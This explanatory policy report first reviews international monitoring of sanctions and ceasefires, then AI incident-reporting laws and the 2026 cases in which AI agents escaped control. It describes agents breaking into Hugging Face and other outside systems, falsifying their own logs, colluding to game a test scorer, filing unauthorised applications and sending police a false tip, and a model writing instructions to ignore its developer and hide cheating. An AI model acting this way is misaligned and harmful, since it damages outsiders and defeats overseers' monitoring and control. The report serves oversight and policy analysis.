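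On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the yearly renewal of the panel's mandate. tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan* notes that China abstained. The other 13 members voted in favour. Russia argued that the sanctions were out of date and should have a time limit. It also had a more immediate reason. In the panel's last days, some of its experts reported that debris from a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean weapon. If so, Russia was violating an arms embargo that it had voted for.

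In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work outside the UN. The team uses its members' own information and open sources. Before publishing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), it told 35 countries what it was going to publish and included any substantial new information they sent back.

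UN resolutions required every country to send North Korean workers home by 2019. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*, the team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still abroad, nearly all in China and Russia, and that they earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The highest estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lowest, which suggests how little outsiders can see in China and Russia.

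North Korea called the team a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*). That alone means little, since a government under sanctions has every reason to reject such findings. The more serious problem is that all eleven members are American allies or close partners. The old panel's findings were harder to dismiss as Western propaganda when a Russian and a Chinese expert had taken part. The panel also represented a body that every UN member had a duty to cooperate with, whereas the new team can only request cooperation.

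In return, the team has gained some freedom, since it can report that Russia disguises North Korean workers as students without needing Russia's agreement. In October 2026 its members welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and its workers abroad (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). But the United States, Australia and several EU countries belong to the team, and they might have imposed the sanctions without a joint report. There is no sign that the team's work has changed China's or Russia's behaviour, and about 10,000 new North Korean workers arrived in China between January 2025 and January 2026. The team's eleven governments still want the Council to bring back the old panel.

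### When the accused can block the response

Those who set up monitoring bodies usually need the consent of the powerful, who rarely agree to a body that can act against them or their friends. Russia voted on the future of a panel that was collecting evidence about it. It had earlier protected an ally in the same way by closing the investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. It could also block the OSCE's mission in Ukraine while it was a party to the conflict there. South Sudan and Uganda are both members of IGAD.

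States with no stake in a violation can also hinder the response to it. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments little in Iraq's. If a violation threatens only the violator's neighbours, there may never be a majority willing to bear the cost of sanctions.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens if the Council does nothing. Russia could end the panel monitoring the sanctions on North Korea by vetoing its yearly renewal, but it couldn't end the sanctions themselves because they have no expiry date. Bodies with permanent mandates and automatic penalties, like the UN sanctions that returned on Iran, are therefore harder to block later, though the permanent members still have to accept these terms at the start.

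Vetoes can be defended on the grounds that a majority can be wrong and a powerful accuser can be mistaken or dishonest. In March 2003 the United States and Britain gave up seeking a new resolution to authorise war against Iraq after France and Russia threatened to veto one. The threat did not prevent the invasion, but it kept the Council from endorsing a false accusation about Iraq's weapons. In the cases of Syria and North Korea, however, Russia both opposed penalties based on disputed evidence and removed the people who were gathering the evidence.

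The ceasefire of 27 November 2024 between Israel and Lebanon followed more than a year of fighting between Israel and Hezbollah, an armed movement backed by Iran. It set up a committee, known as the Mechanism, to receive complaints. The United States chaired the committee, and France, the UN peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon, and the Israeli and Lebanese armies took part. Hezbollah had no seat on it, although it had done most of the fighting on the Lebanese side.

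By November 2025 the peacekeepers had counted more than 7,500 violations of Lebanese airspace and nearly 2,500 violations on the ground, overwhelmingly by Israel. Lebanon told the Security Council that Israel had committed 2,036 violations in the last three months of that year. Israel complained mainly about Hezbollah's weapons stores and its efforts to rearm. Such lists are hard to compare because a drone that crosses the border for an hour and a rocket store that stays hidden for months each count as one violation.

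Israel and Lebanon could not expect the same results from a complaint. When Israel reported a suspected weapons store, the Mechanism could pass the location to the Lebanese army, which could search it and remove what it found. If Israel was not satisfied, it could bomb the site, which it said the agreement's self-defence clause allowed. Lebanon could report an air strike but could not stop the next one, and the Mechanism's chair was Israel's closest ally. In December 2025 both governments added civilian representatives, which made the Mechanism more useful as a channel for talks, but it did not prevent a return to open war between Israel and Hezbollah in March 2026.

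### Help or punishment

Whether tougher responses would improve compliance depends on why parties break their promises. *On Compliance* (1993), by the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that most governments intend to keep the treaties they sign. It attributes most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money, skill or control, or the time it takes to carry out a promise. For example, a government might sign a ban on a chemical but have no laboratory that can detect it. Punishing that government would be costly and would not give it a laboratory. The paper recommends clearer rules, practical help, and regular meetings where governments must explain their conduct to one another. Scholars call this view the managerial school.

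George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom wrote the best-known statement of the enforcement school, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that most states comply with most treaties, but pointed out that many treaties ask for little. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

Suppose a state plans to build 100 missiles. If a treaty sets the limit at 110, the state will comply without inspectors or penalties. If the limit is 20, the state has to give up missiles it wants and is tempted to cheat. If the penalty for cheating is 3 and the gain from cheating rises from 0.1 to 3 on the same scale, the chance of punishment needed to deter the state rises from about 3% to 50%. Comparing only the compliance rates could mislead a researcher into concluding that enforcement is unnecessary,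 because the state could comply with the first treaty without changing its plans.

This is a strong objection to using compliance rates as evidence, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe how many missiles a state would have built without the treaty. Someone determined to defend the enforcement school could call every successful agreement shallow after the fact. Chayes and Chayes never denied that some governments cheat deliberately, so the two schools disagree less about particular cases than about which cases are typical.

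Several of the cases so far fit the managerial account well. Romania invited inspectors to examine what its old regime had done. Most pilots who report an error did not mean to make it. Syria's present government is cooperating but cannot complete its declaration, partly because evidence has disappeared. Threatening penalties would achieve little, but money and experts might help.

Assad's Syria, North Korea and Russia all fit the enforcement account. North Korea hid plutonium from the IAEA, and Russia knows what the sanctions on North Korea forbid because it voted for them. Offers of help could not have removed these governments' reasons for cheating.

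The ceasefire violations are harder to classify. Both sides in Hodeidah could point to an ambiguous clause about "local security forces", but each also chose the meaning that left it in control. In South Sudan, some short skirmishes far from the capital may have begun without orders from the top. The violation in July 2016 looks different. A side agreement set a numerical limit on the soldiers each party could keep in Juba, so a clearer text would not have helped. The government had far exceeded its limit, but the monitors could not establish how many soldiers it had there, and the fighting that broke out in the city destroyed the ceasefire.

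Offering help first and seeing who accepts it can separate violators who overlooked a problem from those who knew about it. The team that monitors sanctions on North Korea did something like this when it warned 35 governments before publishing and offered public credit to any that investigated or sent workers home. A government that had failed to notice a few dozen labourers on a building site could easily correct the problem, while one that had issued the workers student visas already knew they were there.

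## What AI developers must report, and how the incidents of 2026 came to light

When an AI model breaks a rule during an internal test, the developer may be the only one able to notice, so the European Union and three American states have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents to a public authority. In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, got into the computer systems of several outside organisations, but none of these laws clearly required a report.

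### The duties compared

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 3(49) defines a serious incident, but DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. Companies can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines in days.

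The California Legislature passed the first of the American laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect a year later and use essentially the same definition of an incident.

| Rule | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
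| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | As in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | As in the Act | None of its own |
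| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident": death, injury or catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Essentially California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
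| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially California's | 72 hours; 24 hours in the most urgent cases | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the company must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

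The information on who receives reports in Illinois comes from the Illinois Senate Democrats, and the information on penalties comes from Latham & Watkins (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which includes the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models in all three.

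California's law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its top class at a tenth of that. Only a few models exceed California's threshold today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Every developer of such a model in California must report, but the state can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is therefore less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can be fined, while the EU can fine companies up to 3%. A fine that small will hardly deter a company from staying silent, although fear for its reputation might.

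California keeps the reports confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. From 1 January 2027, it must publish a yearly summary without names. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months.

### Who brought the incidents to light

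The table sets out seven cases from 2026. Its last column concerns only the laws above.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Notice to those affected and to authorities | Who made it public | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Traced to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face had detected it itself; OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part days later | California: no. EU: disputed |
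| OpenAI agents take over DseWiki, a German website | May | Before Reuters reported it | European Commission, by 7 September | Reuters, 4 September | California: no. EU: unclear |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | About a month before it gave notice | Australian government, 10 September | In the press by 23 September | No clear duty |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | Anthropic, 30 July | No clear duty |
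| Anthropic's model files visa applications | May and August | By early October | US government, from Anthropic | Anthropic, October | No clear duty |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | July | Late September | Philadelphia police, early October | Anthropic, October | No clear duty |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies in an outside laboratory's test | At least about two months before publication | Nearly two months before publication | Unclear | The Wall Street Journal | No clear duty |

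Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. It stopped the intrusion and announced it without knowing who was responsible, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If the company had missed the intrusion, the public might have learned of it much later or not at all.

Reporters uncovered the German case. Thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on DseWiki, which they had permission to read but not to change, according to The Brussels Times. OpenAI had sent the European Commission an incident report but had not told the public. It later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. OpenAI has also acknowledged other cases, including an intrusion into the software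 library RubyGems, only after outsiders had published them.

Anthropic announced its own cases, but Google disclosed what Gemini had done only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked it for comment. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) makes the visa case sound like a clerical error. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in two separate months. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

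In July KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had disclosed such failures, and warned that the others' silence was little evidence that they had had none. Similar incidents at Google, Meta and Alibaba have since become public. California's Attorney General says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, far more than the number of cases with published details. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were not 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell from the total alone.

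### Where the time went

In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the agent's access on 18 June and OpenAI's notice to the government on 10 September. OpenAI had known for about a month, so the access must have gone unnoticed for roughly 53 days. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have required notice by about day 56, and a 15-day deadline like California's by about day 68. Most of the delay came before discovery, when neither deadline would have started.

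The false police tip is a clearer example. Anthropic took about two months to detect it and then told the Philadelphia police within a couple of weeks. The police complained about the whole delay, but a stricter reporting deadline would have removed only the delay after detection.

Developers can shorten the first part only by monitoring their models more closely. OpenAI has asked California to require this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

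OpenAI emailed its notice to the Australian government at a general public inbox. It later apologised for how it had handled the case and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. An email to a general inbox fulfils a duty to send notice, but it may go unread for days. Developers need a known contact, as did pilots in 1974 and governments facing an outbreak.

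### What investors learn

Investors might also learn of AI incidents through the disclosures that American securities law requires of companies with publicly traded shares. But these companies generally have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's harmful advice to one customer may not visibly affect a very large company's accounts. Private companies do not make the same regular filings, and Anthropic did not file for a stock market listing until October 2026.

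Securities filings are a poor substitute for incident reports because they are meant to help people value a company. A safety regulator may also need to know about a failure that cost the company little but could cost much more next time.

### Why California's threshold was not met

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

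The law defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

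The breach caused no known death or injury, which rules out the first and third. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Nobody has claimed damage on that scale at Hugging Face, so the second does not apply either.

The fourth is less clear, because it requires no injury or damage. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, so KQED reads the exclusion too broadly when it writes that it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. METR, a research organisation that OpenAI allowed to investigate, reported that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. It published its findings on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke.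 OpenAI could reply that a test of hacking naturally invites a model to cover its tracks, or that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Those are reasonable arguments, but they depend on judgement, and the developer makes the first judgement.

Lawmakers chose the high threshold deliberately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, would have required outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener believes the earlier bill would have covered the breach, but he is not a neutral source, and his claim is untested because the bill never became law.

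At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because individual reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a year had no reportable incidents or companies failed to report them. The first yearly summary may give a total without a way to check it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks before governments decide on stricter rules. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. On the state's reading, SB 53 produced no mandatory report of the best-known incident of the law's first year. When California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November, it relied on older laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance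 (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days. But they define a reportable incident in essentially the same way, so the Hugging Face incident would probably have fallen below their threshold too and gone unreported.

### Whether the EU duty covered the breach

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta set out the argument that it did not, because the breach led to no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

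The Act could also be read to cover the attack. An incident counts if it leads "directly or indirectly" to one of the listed harms, and the Act does not say how much harm to property is serious. If the agents reached personal data, a lawyer could argue that the breach infringed data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right in the EU. Shortly after the attack, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether anyone had taken customers' data.

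A second difficulty is that the Act does not generally apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was running an internal evaluation. One of the models was unreleased, and OpenAI identified another as GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider could therefore argue that the Act does not cover even the most dangerous test of a new model, although the law is meant for the most dangerous models. The Commission could reply that an attack on another company's live servers goes beyond testing.

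OpenAI lost little by reporting without settling these questions, because the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office found the company's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which may produce the first official answer. Until then, a less cautious developer could read the same text and decide in good faith not to report.

### What Washington has asked for

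No US federal law clearly requires developers to report that an agent has escaped their control. In September 2024 a House committee approved a bill that would have had a federal agency study voluntary reporting of AI incidents, but Congress did not pass it. An executive order has since set up a voluntary regime for frontier models, and in September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and audits.

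Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications prompted a firmer demand. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force announced on 4 October, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. No law backs the demand, so it has no fixed threshold, deadline or penalty, though companies that depend on federal contracts and goodwill may comply anyway.

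The next day three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published more precise voluntary guidance. It defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the rules or controls its operator had set, even if no outsider is harmed. The guidance separately treats cases in which an attacker has tricked an agent into misbehaving, because the remedy is different. It also defines a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and offers developers channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the agencies.

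By this definition, the visa applications and the takeover of DseWiki both look like control incidents, although the applications did no apparent damage. OpenAI's proposed amendment to the California law would probably cover the Hugging Face breach, but not the visa applications or the false police tip, since neither compromised an outsider's confidential information. The choice between the two definitions depends on whether a regulator mainly wants to know about damage to third parties or about models that ignore their limits.

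### The case for reporting near misses

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory reports cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara notes that the public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, government testers, developers and the companies that rogue agents had breached. Existing reporting laws did not reliably make these cases public.

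The recommendation addresses internal use because most of the incidents in the table happened while developers were testing their models. SB 53 does not exclude internal use, and its reporting form must include a question about it. But a model will rarely kill or injure anyone during testing, so a reporting threshold based mostly on physical harm leaves out most testing incidents.

Near misses matter because serious harm is too rare to teach much. Suppose that agents escape their controls 200 times in a year, that one escape in fifty does serious harm, and that the same faulty safeguard contributes to a tenth of all escapes, harmful or not. A regulator that hears only of harm gets four reports. The chance that even one of them involves the faulty safeguard is

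$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

A regulator that hears of all 200 escapes should receive about 20 reports involving it, enough to notice a pattern. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, but only as a working definition, because it found no agreed definition as of July 2025. It lists several uses for such reports, including testing whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance.

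GovAI also wants developers to preserve specified data and make it easier to tell which developer's agent took an action. Hugging Face could describe the attack on 16 July but did not know the agents were OpenAI's. Without better ways to identify agents, a victim may not know which developer to contact. The brief's other proposals include independent investigations of the most serious cases and follow-up to check that developers fix what failed.

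### Overload, liability and premature reports

Critics of a low threshold worry that regulators will receive more reports than they can handle. For losses of control, the numbers so far look manageable. If ten developers each reported 80 cases a year, the total would be 800, about as many reports as NASA's aviation system received every two working days in 2023. But the total could be far larger if every small deviation by every agent were reportable. The 18,000 messages on DseWiki, for example, could be counted as one incident or as 18,000. A sensible rule would group events with the same cause, and would require a few lines about a near miss and a full account only of serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum prefers to leave many near misses to voluntary exchange, which would reduce regulators' work but let companies decide what regulators learn.

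Liability is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report may state what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Such a report helps prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use it against the company. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own figure of more than 80 losses of control. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that exemption does not stop the state from using them against the sender. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours for early, candid reports. This protection would have to be narrow, or a company could escape the consequences of a reckless test by reporting it.

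Companies also object that a report written within three days may be wrong. OpenAI said it delayed reporting in Australia because its investigation was unfinished. Agents' logs take time to interpret, and an early mistake can mislead a regulator or wrongly blame another firm. But the affected party can change its passwords and save its own logs before it has a complete explanation. To deal with early mistakes, the EU Code requires updates and California lets developers amend their first report. A regulator could still treat a tentative first notice as a confession, or punish a company for correcting it.

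### What companies choose to disclose

Before the incidents of 2026, developers had published little about how they would report an incident. The Future of Life Institute reviewed documents up to October 2025 and found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Some developers regularly published accounts of how criminals and governments misused their products, but that is a separate subject from incident reporting. Since 2023, Chinese law has required developers to report illegal content and misuse by users to the authorities, though the Institute notes that this duty is not directly tied to catastrophic risks.

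On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing "misalignment", its term for models acting against their developers' or users' intentions. Employees can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. The process is supposed to allow publication before anyone has fully explained the behaviour. Complex cases involving outsiders, such as Hugging Face, are in a separate category.

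OpenAI released six reports with the framework, the earliest about a case from October 2025. In some cases, models hid mistakes from users or left instructions for future versions of themselves. In another, an unreleased model wrote unauthorised instructions for an agent to ignore OpenAI and conceal its cheating. None of these cases would likely meet an injury-based reporting threshold, so OpenAI's voluntary disclosure gave outsiders information that the laws would not have required it to report.

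The company warned that the six reports were not a complete account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. It also still decides what to publish. It said it had earlier stayed quiet about DseWiki because the behaviour resembled something it had already reported. Such omissions matter because a repeat is evidence that the first fix did not work, even if it is less newsworthy than a first case.

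## What regulators and outside investigators can examine at AI developers

To check a developer's account of an incident, outsiders have to examine the company's records and models and question its staff. They can learn very little from inspecting its buildings, because servers look the same whether they are handling customers' questions or running a dangerous test, and an engineer can copy a model without anything physical going missing. Investigators therefore need a login and help from someone who knows where the records are, whereas an IAEA inspector can gather physical evidence by weighing plutonium or swabbing a wall.

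### What there is to examine

Computers automatically log which program or account did what, and when. A transcript of a single model run contains the model's actions and often its "chain of thought", the text in which it reasons before acting. Computing records show how many chips a job used and for how long, so they can reveal a test or training run that nobody mentioned. Staff can explain how these records were made and what is missing from them.

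Investigators may also want to run the model, even if the developer uses it only internally, to see whether it would do the same thing again. They can do this through the developer's own systems. A copy of the weights would let them test the model without the developer's help, but anyone who stole that copy would have the model too.

In late July 2026, METR set out what a thorough investigation of an incident like the Hugging Face attack would need. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that the list includes running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. To trace the cause, a developer might have to retrain a model without part of its data. METR got only some of this when it investigated the attack.

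### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR under an agreement of 29 July, while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms in detail. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. They first had two days on OpenAI's premises, and the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published on 26 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

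The agreement's seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and how far the intruders got, as well as OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. METR did not see it beforehand or check its claims.

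OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, and often got it, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had shut that model down, encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers as well.

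For the first two visits, the investigators could examine only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a broader search for any agent that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

They then tested whether this set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. If the set had lacked the agents behind a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 should have been untraceable. From the result, they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The test could not detect messages missing from the board's own records.

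The investigators also had far more text than they could read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, and a token is roughly three-quarters of a word. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than thirty working years to read. The team left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they tended to judge the agents they were reading about charitably. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them.

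### What METR concluded and left open

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, which led them to look for ways to cheat. The investigators estimated that agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, all in small and obvious trials.

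The investigators found no sign that agents had deleted or rewritten the evidence on a larger scale, but they could not rule it out. Agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. The investigators had no transcripts from that week. The report also doesn't establish whether the same models would do something worse in other circumstances.

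OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text except a general description of the terms. It cut some figures and some background on how the main model was trained and used. It also allowed only thirty direct quotations from chains of thought, so the investigators paraphrased others. The private version had more than a hundred direct quotations. The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they point out. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but the statement gives them more assurance than an ordinary company report does.

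The investigators also write that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected decisions they made while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to the records would have had less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has such a right, at least in law. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) summarises these powers, which come from four articles of the Act.

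| Article | What the Commission may do | Known use by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | Requests to dozens of companies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself | None announced |
| 93 | Require corrective measures | None announced |
| 101 | Impose fines | None announced |

The Commission usually starts by requesting information. The law, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets it request the documents that the Act already obliges developers to draw up, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Commission, can also ask it to request information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request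 must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine.

If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model. It can appoint outside experts to do so and ask for access through a software interface or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can then require the developer to meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. The fines in Article 101 apply to developers that withhold information or access as well as to those that break the underlying rules. Penalizing refusal is essential when a violator can hide everything in a closed area, as the inspection systems described earlier showed.

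As adopted in 2024, these articles did not let the Commission enter a developer's offices, though another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets it enter those of very large online platforms. The Commission depends on the company to search its own records honestly. An evaluation under Article 92 could reveal what a model can do, but not necessarily what thousands of copies did one weekend in July.

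### The requests of August and October

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their incidents before these powers took effect. Officials said on 31 July that both companies would send more information and that a formal follow-up was possible (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission announced them on 1 September. Mondaq divides the requests into two sets, one of which went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement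 Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said only that some leading developers had received requests and others had not because they were already in close dialogue with her officials.

In October, several outlets reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is unclear whether these were new. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists their subjects as security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use, which closely match the August safety questions. On 11 October, the Arabic-language news site Arab48 was still describing a review of answers to the August requests.

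Other details make a second round seem somewhat more likely, though only the letters or a clear statement from the Commission could settle the question. Punto Informatico links the requests to advice from the Scientific Panel, which Virkkunen had called to a meeting on 9 October. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relies on Euronews, adds that the Commission had found the information the companies volunteered insufficient and wanted details of the incidents themselves.

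The only legal step on record is the Commission's October request for information from two companies, which Mondaq describes as a preliminary tool that comes before formal compliance proceedings. Punto Informatico calls it an investigation, which is fair in everyday language because officials were asking about specific events. It is unclear whether the request is binding. Mondaq treats requests to model developers as binding, but Hardwareluxx distinguishes simple requests from those made by formal decision and says the Commission has not disclosed which kind it sent. As of the Hardwareluxx report, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

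A regulator's request can influence a company even without a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Commission's early proceedings under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in the first year, but that platforms took compliance more seriously once the Commission began sending them questions.

### Can the Commission ask about a model in testing?

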